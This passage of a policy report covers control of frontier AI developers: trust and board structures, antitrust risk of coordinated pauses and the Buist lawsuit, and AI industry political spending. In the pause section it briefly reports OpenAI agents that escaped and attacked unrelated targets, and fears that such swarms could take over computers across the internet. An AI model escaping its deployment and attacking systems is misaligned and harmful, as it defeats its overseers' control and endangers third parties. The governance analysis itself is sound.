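If the same disagreement arose at Anthropic, the safety staff could object, and so could METR's evaluators inside the company. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit rule that the board should decide whether to release a dangerous model. Presumably Amodei would decide unless the board intervened.

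The trustees don't appear to have a direct veto over a release. The company must warn them before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but they have to act through the four directors they elect. Those directors could outvote the other three, order a halt and dismiss Amodei if he ignored it. An ordinary vote of the founders couldn't remove them.

In October, though, one of the Trust's four board seats had been empty since May. Under the rules that loops describes, the chief executive breaks a tie, provided he is a director and has no conflict of interest. If the three directors elected by the Trust had voted to halt a release and the other three had voted to go ahead, Amodei could have broken the tie in favour of his own side. The Trust had a majority of the seats on paper, but it couldn't win a vote without the support of one of the other directors.

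Employees could also affect who controls a developer. OpenAI's staff had no vote in 2023, but they reversed their board's decision by threatening to resign. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's staff have a formal role in overruling the Trust, so a popular chief executive might not need them to make such a threat.

Anthropic now has to publish regular reports because its shares trade on a stock exchange. OpenAI was still private in November 2026, but its managers have to meet California's attorney general every quarter. Neither the reports nor the meetings would necessarily reveal to outsiders that someone had objected to a release and been overruled.

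### A public mission without a public vote

The best argument for these bodies is that someone has to be able to forgo profit. Shareholders can ordinarily replace directors who hold back a profitable model, but OpenAI's shareholders can't appoint or remove directors, and Anthropic's can't remove those the Trust elects. Trustees who choose their successors are also common at universities and charitable foundations, where they help an institution keep to its purpose when that purpose is unpopular.

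The case against them is that very few people hold this power and nobody elected them. Frazier called the choice of Anthropic's trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's seven founders and up to five trustees total at most 12 people, and the OpenAI Foundation has 11 directors. Each group is well under the limit of 25 people that nonplus used to define extreme concentration of power.

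Voters have an indirect link to OpenAI through its agreements with the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware. But the voters of those two states are a small part of humanity, to which OpenAI says it owes its primary duty. Anthropic has no comparable agreement with an elected official. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed that more government control would not obviously be better.

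These bodies seem more useful against investors than against a company's own leaders, who helped choose many of their members. They do even less to protect everyone else from the company's power. A trustee who thought Anthropic was the most responsible developer would have a good reason to help it dominate the others, and could do so without betraying the mission.

### What a reviewer could verify

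An assurance review could establish whether the checks on a dozen people with this much power exist and work as described, but it can't decide whether they ought to have that power. Not For Private Gain's report of September 2026 shows how little outsiders can confirm. It reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general, rated the company compliant on five, and could only presume compliance on eight. It rated three potentially non-compliant, including the mission-only rule, and the other four partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

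A reviewer with access to the companies' files could replace most of those presumptions with findings:

- **Documents.** Is the contract that gives OpenAI's safety committee its approval right still in force, and what does it cover? Who can amend Anthropic's trust agreement, and by what majority?
- **Decisions.** For each recent release, when did the committee or board receive the evidence, did anyone object, and what happened next?
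- **Resources.** Do the overseers have their own staff and lawyers?
- **Interests.** Which directors profit from the company's decisions? *OpenAI Report Card* puts Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion, and two directors who joined in July run companies that are significant customers.
- **Vacancies and ties.** Could the independent members win a vote today, with the seats that are actually filled?

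The reviewer could also run a drill in which the committee orders a halt to a fictional release. The reviewer would time how long the order takes to reach the engineers and check whether anyone could still deploy the model. This would test the technical controls as well as the legal ones.

In October 2023, OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive. Because the board also depended on other people, a reviewer would have needed to ask whether key staff would stay, whether investors could withhold money, and whether a supplier could hire the whole workforce. Contracts and confidential interviews could answer some of these questions, although people don't always know in advance how they will behave in a crisis.

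The results should go to someone outside the company. Under the Joint Commitment, an independent committee of the board would receive the auditors' reports, but a review of corporate control would also examine that committee. At OpenAI, the attorneys general could receive the report as well. Anthropic would have to choose an outside recipient or publish the report.

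## Agreements to slow AI development and antitrust law

If a developer's board halts a dangerous model, the only effect may be that customers move to a less careful rival. Developers could avoid this by stopping together, but competitors who agree to hold back their products may be forming an illegal cartel. The companies best placed to make such an agreement are also the ones whose power already worries people.

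*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) uses a 2023 open letter to show that an appeal to conscience doesn't solve the problem. The letter, published by the Future of Life Institute, asked developers to stop training larger models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Each may have thought itself more careful than its rivals, and none could be confident that the others would stop too.

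### How courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so judges have to decide which restraints are unreasonable, and they do so in two main ways.

Under the per se rule, courts condemn certain kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without asking why the companies made them or whether they did any good. The Supreme Court explained in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high" that judges ordinarily needn't look further.

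Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. This usually takes three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition.
2. The companies show that it also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible.
3. The plaintiff shows that the companies could have got the same benefit with a milder restriction.

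If the plaintiff fails at the third step, the court weighs the harm against the benefit. The Court applied this rule-of-reason analysis in the NCAA case because college football teams must agree on some rules before they have a game to sell. It still struck down the association's limits on televised games. AI developers would find it harder to get the same treatment because each can sell a model without help from the others.

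### A six-month delay

Suppose four developers supply the whole market, and tests show that each developer's new model could help attackers break into power grids. The chief executives agree in writing not to release a model for six months.

Under the per se rule, the plaintiffs would mainly have to prove that the four companies compete and that they agreed to withhold their products. The written agreement proves both, and the court would not consider the power grids. Customers who sued would still have to show that the delay cost them money, but they could then recover three times their loss. If ten million subscribers paid $20 a month and the delay made their subscriptions worth a tenth less for six months, they would lose $120 million and could recover $360 million.

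The rule of reason would at least let the companies try to justify their agreement. At the first step, the plaintiffs would have little trouble showing harm to competition, because customers who wanted a better model would have nowhere else to go. At the second step, the companies would have to offer a justification, and *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) would undercut an appeal to safety. In that case, an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding on the ground that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so an industry could not argue in court that competition made its work less safe.

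The developers might do better to argue that buyers can't easily tell a safe model from a dangerous one, so a common safety test would inform them and make competition work better. This could justify a shared test, but it is a poor defence of a shared release date, because a developer that repaired its model in one month would have to wait another five. The plaintiffs could reply, at the third step, that each company should have been free to release its model once it passed.

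Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies than with engineers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who aren't customers. But finding out could take years of litigation, and many company lawyers would advise against the agreement even if they expected to win.

### Stronger commitments, greater legal risk

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a pause that depends on test results. When a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, which stop developing similar models. Everyone resumes once researchers have investigated the capability and the models meet a safety threshold. Felstead compares the legal risk of several versions, and adds the option of a law that requires developers to stop:

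| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Weakness as a safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers pauses | Intermediate | One company's failed test still stops another's work, so a court may see a joint restriction |
| The developers agree with one another to pause | High, with a danger of per se treatment | It works only for those who sign |
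| A statute orders developers to stop at a threshold | Largely absent | Congress is unlikely to pass one soon |

An agreement to pause AI development is more credible when developers must notify one another, let others verify that they have stopped, and face consequences for cheating. In an antitrust case, these terms would also help prove that the companies had an agreement and show what it restricted. A vague understanding would be harder to prosecute, but developers would have less reason to trust it.

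### From a verified pause to a lawsuit

By June 2026 Anthropic had publicly raised the possibility of a pause. In an essay that Felstead quotes, the company's Anthropic Institute discussed recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic did not think AI had reached that point, but expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. That would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides disputes.

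In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among them. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, also wanted developers to start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government got involved. That would save time but expose the companies to more antitrust risk.

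The Banks-Schiff bill in Congress concerned a more modest kind of cooperation, sharing threat information. A developer that warns its rivals about a new attack does not limit anyone's output, so the warning is much easier to defend than an agreement to pause development. Sharing can still create antitrust risk if the companies also use the channel to discuss release dates.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than sharing warnings in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI progress had sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by OpenAI's escaped agents, which had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet, and he thought an extra year or two for alignment research would greatly reduce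 the danger.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, developers would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do regardless of the others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not want to halt training. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and suggested that the government could "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

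Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis responded favourably the same day. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

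Others were less enthusiastic. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, compared the idea to the oil exporters' cartel and wrote that Zuckerberg did not want to join one. Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy", but later that month he signed the Joint Commitment with six companies. The commitment asked for internal controls and audits but did not limit the speed of development.

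### What the plaintiffs in *Buist* would have to prove

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the company behind Grok) in the federal court for Northern California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, and that this made the subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers nationwide and seek triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement.

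The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, and cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the proposal and the other executives' replies were the acceptance. They also treat his remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk, and Altman's decision not to wait as evidence of intent. If a court accepted that reasoning, executives would have a reason not to ask in public whether a plan was lawful.

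As Stan points out, the plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Under the per se rule they wouldn't need to, since good motives are no defence to an output restriction. They object to a private arrangement between the companies, not to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI could kill everyone if profit-making companies control its safety through self-serving agreements.

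The plaintiffs may find the agreement itself hardest to prove. An executive can praise a rival's essay without promising to delay anything, and Amodei had written that parts of his plan needed government support. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), federal courts have dismissed cartel claims that rest only on similar behaviour by competitors, without facts that suggest an agreement. Lehane's statement about several weeks of joint work is more useful to the plaintiffs, but the companies may have discussed security or evaluators rather than the pace of development.

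The plaintiffs would also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed subscribers. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra two months after Amodei's essay, so a court would need evidence that the model would have been better or arrived sooner without the agreement. OpenAI had also shelved an earlier version in September after internal safety tests, and a decision a company makes alone does not violate section 1.

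### Guidance or an exemption

The argument about changing the law reached Congress within days of the alleged agreement. In mid-September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill.

Most specialists seem to think Congress would go too far if it exempted agreements to slow AI development from antitrust law. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts how the law should treat competing developers who agree to slow the release of new capabilities. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reproduces their answers without names. Almost none of them wanted a special exemption, and the most common view was that existing law is adequate but some official guidance would help.

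A few respondents thought even guidance was unnecessary. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under current law. Another thought the major developers had already shown that their incentives did not protect the public, and wanted regulation in advance instead of an exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

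Antitrust agencies could issue general guidelines or respond to a particular plan. A company can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. The Federal Trade Commission issues similar advisory opinions. Both agencies have opened an inquiry into new guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead reports that several respondents want protection for AI safety work. The guidelines could, for example, specify when a pause would qualify for the rule of reason.

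One respondent to the Chamber raised the more fundamental objection that officials have no training in weighing safety against a loss of competition, and that *Professional Engineers* may forbid them to do it. If they did so for safety, they would find it hard to refuse other worthy causes. This is a good reason to confine guidance to cooperation that leaves each developer free to decide when to release, such as joint research on testing.

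A guidance letter from the Justice Department doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, such as those in *Buist*, so companies that want protection from every potential plaintiff need a statute. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead suggested that Congress create safe harbours for safety collaboration, or an exemption modelled on the existing one for cybersecurity information. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) includes joint safety testing, information sharing and the pooling of resources among the kinds of cooperation worth protecting.

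Accounts differ on how broad an exemption the companies want. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering conversations. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations would let developers compare what they had learned about a dangerous model but not agree on when to release it.

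Felstead would not give developers a general exemption from antitrust law. He thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires them to halt at defined thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Amodei (2026) moved in this direction in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes legislation with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If Congress enacted it, developers would no longer need to negotiate that limit with one another, though they would still have strong reason to lobby Congress over where to set it.

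### Who benefits from a slower race

Critics on the left and the right suspect that the companies want an exemption for commercial reasons. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, written for the Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and argue that developers can hold properly structured safety talks without one. The Trump administration's term, "moat-digging", implies much the same motive. In *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, Hallas (2026) reports critics' fears that the safety campaign will sideline American companies that favour open models.

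The motives for wanting a pause are hard to establish, partly because the critics disagree about Anthropic's position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, with two consecutive profitable quarters. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending money so fast. A company could have either motive and still be right about the danger, and the effects of a pause are easier to analyse than the motives for it.

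An agreement to pause AI development can help newcomers if it covers only the leading companies, but it preserves existing leads if it covers everybody. For example, the leading developer might be three months ahead of its nearest rival and a year ahead of a start-up. If all three pause for six months, the leader keeps its three-month lead and sells the best model on the market for an extra half-year. If only the two leading companies pause, the start-up may close half of its one-year gap with the leader.

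The kind of slowdown that helps newcomers is the one safety advocates like least. Anthropic warned that a slowdown which lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". Amodei says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Keeping that advantage may persuade companies to accept coordinated pacing, but it is also what the critics object to.

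A law could reduce this effect by applying only to models above a capability threshold, so that smaller developers could keep working until their models reached it. It could also end each pause automatically, or when independent evaluators find that the danger has passed, so that the leaders could not prolong it. The leading developer would stay ahead of its nearest rival, but it could not use the pause to keep out a start-up whose models were well below the frontier.

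### Few developers or many

Some people might accept a more concentrated industry if it made coordinating on safety easier. Antitrust authorities worry about concentrated markets partly because a few companies can collude more easily than many, and the same logic should apply to a safety agreement. A simple textbook model of a cartel illustrates this logic.

Suppose that *n* identical companies share a yearly profit *P* as long as they cooperate. A company that cheats takes all of *P* for one year, after which the others retaliate and nobody makes a profit. If a dollar next year is worth *d* dollars today, a company that cooperates for ever earns the equivalent of (*P*/*n*)/(1 − *d*). This is at least as much as it could make by cheating when

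*d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Two companies can therefore cooperate if they value next year's dollar at 50 cents or more. Four would have to value it at 75 cents, and ten at 90 cents.

However, this result depends on retaliation. A developer that broke a pause and automated its research might get too far ahead for its rivals to punish, as in Cotra's scenario. A pause might then be almost as hard to sustain with two developers as with ten, so verification probably matters more than the number of developers.

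There is too little evidence to tell whether having fewer developers would make it easier to agree on a slowdown. The leaders of three rival companies welcomed Amodei's proposal on the day he published it, which suggests that a small group can at least start talking quickly. But in 2023, when far fewer companies had models as good as GPT-4, none of them paused. Reducing the number of American developers would also not make Chinese developers stop, and one of Anthropic's own conditions for a useful pause is that developers in more than one country take part.

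A smaller industry would also create problems. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that an unregulated AI oligopoly would harm national security and politics as well as the economy, and that rules set in advance would work better than antitrust suits afterwards. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* replies that AI markets still have plenty of entry and rivalry, and that lasting market power remains "elusive". Even if this is right, a broad exemption looks unwise, because it would let the companies weaken the rivalry that now restrains them.

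Competition among AI developers can also make it easier for a government to act on safety. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models in June 2026, customers could turn to OpenAI or Google. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, the order might have left hospitals and government agencies without a comparable model, and officials would have been more reluctant to issue it. With fewer developers, fewer engineers would also be looking independently for any given flaw.

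A shared auditor could give a large industry much of the benefit of a small one. If every developer had to check every other, four developers would need 6 relationships and twelve would need 66. With a shared auditor, twelve developers would need only 12. A statute could give the auditor its authority, which would also remove most of the antitrust problem. But the auditor would hold a good deal of power, and if it ordered a halt by mistake, customers could not turn to another developer as they did in June.

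## Developers' influence over the rules they face

A shared auditor would have to decide what to test and what counts as a pass, and every developer would want to influence those decisions. Developers can try to do so by spending money on elections, lobbying officials, and supplying the technical knowledge and tests that regulators lack. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or some of its firms, shapes the rules to its own advantage.

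### Two networks of super PACs

In the 2026 elections, the AI industry relied mainly on super PACs, political committees that can accept unlimited contributions if they campaign independently of candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Two rival networks account for most of that spending.

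| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no federal freeze on state laws without them |
| Best-known backers | The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic and some of its staff |
| Spending on candidates | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |
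| Largest race | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Alex Bores |

These figures come from federal filings. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* gives the first network's total. The second total adds the figures for Public First's Democratic and Republican arms on 1 December, from Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that Leading the Future's main donors (the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders) had given $125 million in total. Brockman also signed the Joint Commitment in September. A month later, Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, contrasted OpenAI executives' calls for federal safety rules with the candidates Brockman was helping to elect. The two positions aren't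 strictly contradictory, since someone can want light federal rules and no state ones.

Public First's money is harder to trace because much of it comes from Public First Action, a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic (2026) has disclosed giving the non-profit $40 million and says the group may not use the money to influence any candidate's election. But if the group would have spent $40 million on public education anyway, the gift freed the same amount of other donors' money for campaigning. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group said by June that it had raised over $80 million, at a time when Anthropic had given only $20 million, so around $60 million had come from other donors.

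Voters would have learned little of this from the advertisements. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a Utah candidate for fighting back against MAGA, Trump's movement, while its Republican arm called a Texas candidate a "MAGA warrior". Public First's two arms also tailored their message about Trump to each audience, and none of these advertisements mentioned AI.

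### What the networks got for their money

Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, an AI regulation bill, ran for a seat in Congress. His primary drew more than $40 million of outside money and was the most expensive House primary of the cycle. He lost, even though Public First, which supported him, spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future, which opposed him. Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore helped to defeat Bores, but the candidate who beat him did not clearly disagree with him on the issue.

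By the general election, the AI industry's support had become awkward for candidates. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent about $5 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. In late October, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. That month, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

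A super PAC can hide results like these by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future modelled itself on, claimed winners in 86 of its 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) counted wins in all 74 races where Fairshake's candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive races. The same caution applies to CNBC's July report that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had already won their primaries.

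Spending on a safe seat may still gain a group influence, because the winner may be grateful and other legislators may avoid offending a group that could spend millions against them. White thinks much of Fairshake's leverage in Congress came from that fear, and that the group's losses have reduced its leverage.

### Lobbyists and technical experts

Lobbyists can approach whoever wins an election. In April 2026 Anthropic set up an ordinary political action committee, which, unlike a super PAC, can give money directly to candidates and sitting lawmakers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) says that employees fund it voluntarily and can each give up to $5,000 a year. These sums are far smaller than those of the super PACs, but a small donation can help a lobbyist get a meeting. The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power*, a newsletter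 article, counted 307 lobbyists working for a group of large technology companies in the first quarter of 2026. It also found that Meta had put more than $65 million into at least four super PACs of its own.

Developers' influence through expertise leaves far fewer records than their influence through elections or lobbying. OpenAI's experts were on hand when the Commerce Department tested GPT-5.6, and California's SB 53 holds each developer to its own safety framework. Officials had sensible reasons for both arrangements, because the people who built a model usually know the most about how it fails.

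A developer can benefit from its influence over the rules without lying. It can truthfully describe the tests it already runs, and a regulator with few staff may treat the list as complete. The regulator would then tend to miss the same risks the developer misses, including any that come from the developer's own power.

### The charge that safety rules protect large firms

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, accuses Amodei of using fear of AI to win regulations that only Anthropic could easily meet. He calls the result a "DMV for AI" and predicts queues for models like those for driving licences at American state offices. The *Washington Examiner* opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) compares Amodei to a drug company that designs the approval process for cheaper generic copies. It argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing, that limits on open models would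 push customers towards companies such as Anthropic, and that a ten-person start-up could not comply with rules written for a firm of Anthropic's size.

Suppose a required set of tests costs each developer $10 million a year, regardless of size.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost of the tests as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | $20 billion | 0.05% |
| Challenger | $1 billion | 1% |
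| Start-up | $50 million | 20% |

The leader earns back the cost of the tests in less than five hours. If the start-up had been making a 15% profit margin, the tests would turn its $7.5 million profit into a $2.5 million loss. The leader would therefore gain from the rule even if the tests were excellent and nobody had designed them to hurt anyone.

Standards modelled on the leading developer's practices can do the same damage less visibly. A rule might require developers to monitor how people use a model and to withdraw it if something goes wrong. A company that runs its model on its own servers can comply, but one that publishes its model's weights cannot do either once people have downloaded them. The rule would effectively ban open models without mentioning them.

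Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, concedes that large companies usually find compliance easier, but points out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. The example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, though it is less reassuring about AI, an industry that is already so expensive to enter.

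### Amodei's reply

In August 2026 Amodei answered the charge on the social network X, in an exchange with the investor Gavin Baker. He denied that the choice was between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely, and said that everything depends on what the regulation contains. He argued that fair procedures can spread power, as courts do when they protect people who would fare badly under mob justice.

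He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. SB 53 exempts small developers completely, and the federal tests that Anthropic has advocated would be stricter for frontier models than for those behind the frontier. The ten-person start-up would fall far below the revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's proposed law, so that law would not apply to it. It is less clear that the challenger in the example would benefit.

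Suppose that the tests now cost $40 million for the leader's frontier model and $4 million for the challenger's less advanced one, and that developers with revenue below $500 million pay nothing. The challenger still pays a larger share of its revenue, 0.4% compared with the leader's 0.2%. The leader has 20 times the challenger's revenue, so its tests would have to cost more than 20 times as much for the fees alone to favour the challenger.

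Delay could change the answer. If the frontier tests take two months, and the new model would have raised the leader's revenue by 5%, the leader loses another $167 million:

$20 billion × 2/12 × 5% ≈ $167 million

Its total burden rises to about 1% of revenue, and Amodei is right that the challenger has the advantage. But once the challenger builds a frontier model, it must also pay $40 million, or 4% of its revenue. Such rules therefore help a smaller company follow the leader more than overtake it.

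Amodei's other argument is that AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power", whatever the government does. He attributes this mostly to scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers use more compute. His argument fits the economics that Korinek and Vipra described, and it weakens the suggestion that the industry would have many equal competitors without safety rules. But a tendency toward concentration doesn't justify a rule that makes it worse. Amodei also has an obvious interest in calling the tendency inevitable, because his company benefits from it.

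### What open weights spread

Sacks's side of the argument puts much of its hope in open-weight models, which do spread some kinds of power. A customer who can switch to a free model is in a stronger position when a supplier raises its prices. Nobody can withdraw a copy already on someone else's computer, whereas Anthropic's customers all lost Claude Fable 5 in June. Kahn reports that the British government has since begun to assess what harm losing access to the best American models would do. An open model would be a useful backup, even if it was some months behind.

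Amodei replies that open weights merely shift power towards whoever has the most compute and chips. If an open model needs eight chips for each running copy, a university with 80 chips can run ten copies, and a cloud company with 800,000 can run 100,000. Ten copies are enough for drafting letters or teaching a class, but having 10,000 times as many gives the cloud company a large advantage in searching the world's software for flaws or automating AI research.

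Open weights therefore reduce market dominance more than they reduce the kind of lead that worries Cotra. They also don't give users the means to train the next model, so everyone still depends on some well-funded developer choosing to publish it. The hardware advantage might shrink, though, because Chinese developers such as Z.ai are finding ways to make very capable models smaller and cheaper to run, and Apple and Google support models that run on a phone.

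Safety testers still have good reason to be stricter about open models, because users can remove the safeguards and a developer can't recall a dangerous version. A rule could account for this by requiring that open models be tested with their safeguards removed and allowing release if they are not dangerous in that state. A small developer could pass such a test without running servers for customers, which a monitoring requirement would force it to do.

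### Schneier and Sanders on capital and politics

In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (July 2026), Schneier and Sanders think campaigners shouldn't concentrate only on data centres, partly because AI models may become smaller. They support local opposition but believe that AI companies can withstand losing many of the fights. American companies are spending about $750 billion on data centres this year. The market for business software alone is roughly twice that size, and Schneier and Sanders think the companies want all the value that whole industries create, from legal services to medicine.

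They call the resulting concentration of wealth and power "the greatest existential risk facing society today". They argue that companies gain political power by funding campaigns, then use that power to protect their capital. They see both super PAC networks as part of the problem. OpenAI's allies present safety as American dominance under slow federal lawmakers, while Anthropic presents it as heavier regulation that suits its image. They call both versions "more marketing than principled concern". White, quoted by WYSU (2026), likewise thinks the political fight mirrors the companies' commercial rivalry.

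Schneier and Sanders are persuasive about incentives, but they don't show that the dispute has no substance. The networks disagree about whether states may regulate AI, and the answer would matter to a Californian regulator even if both sides had selfish motives. Schneier and Sanders also give no evidence that wealth is a greater danger than the biological weapons or uncontrolled AI that safety tests look for. More usefully, they argue that voters can reject both companies' framing. They propose state regulation, taxes on AI computation, public financing of elections, and "Public AI", which would be developed under public control for public benefit.

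### Spending and its effects

The filings prove that AI companies, their executives and their investors spent a great deal, but not that any rule changed as a result. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the industry's gifts to its super PACs and non-profits at over $180 million. It also makes the much larger claim that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. Supporting that claim for AI would require identifying a rule that would have been different without the money.

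The possible examples of such a rule are suggestive at best. Brennan Center (2025) found that much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 echoed the talking points of industry lobbyists. The lobbyists may have persuaded the administration, or it may already have agreed with them. Amodei writes in his post that Anthropic objected to the lower exemption threshold in SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that never became law. SB 53 later set the threshold at $500 million, which Anthropic was content with. This sequence is consistent with Anthropic having influenced the rule, and in this case its influence would have spared smaller companies.

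Schneier and Sanders describe a more direct use of capital. Officials in Saline, a Michigan township of about 3,000 people, voted to reject a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued and forced a settlement, and construction went ahead. This is good evidence that a rich company can overcome a local decision, but it did so through the courts, and the decision concerned land rather than AI safety. Stan reports that voters elsewhere rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November.

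Leading the Future hadn't obtained its main aim either. CNBC reported in July that Congress was unlikely to pass AI legislation this year. However, the most effective influence might leave no visible trace, because a frightened legislator may never introduce a bill. Researchers could compare how members of Congress who received the industry's support vote on state AI laws with how similar members who didn't receive it vote, but they would have to account for donors choosing candidates who already agree with them.

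### What could check this influence

The easiest improvement would be for Congress to require any non-profit that funds a super PAC to name its large donors. This would cover both Public First Action and Build American AI, the non-profit attached to Leading the Future. The problem extends well beyond AI, as the Brennan Center counted at least $1.9 billion from undisclosed sources in the 2024 federal races. The requirement would also have to cover the companies through which groups pay their bills. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Sledge found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

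Disclosing who paid for political spending doesn't limit how much they can spend. Campaign Legal Center wants better enforcement of the rule that super PACs stay independent of candidates, and ultimately an end to the legal doctrine that allows unlimited spending. That doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's ruling in *Citizens United* (2010), so Congress can't repeal it with an ordinary law. Public financing, which Schneier and Sanders favour, avoids this obstacle because it gives candidates another source of money instead of restricting anyone's spending.

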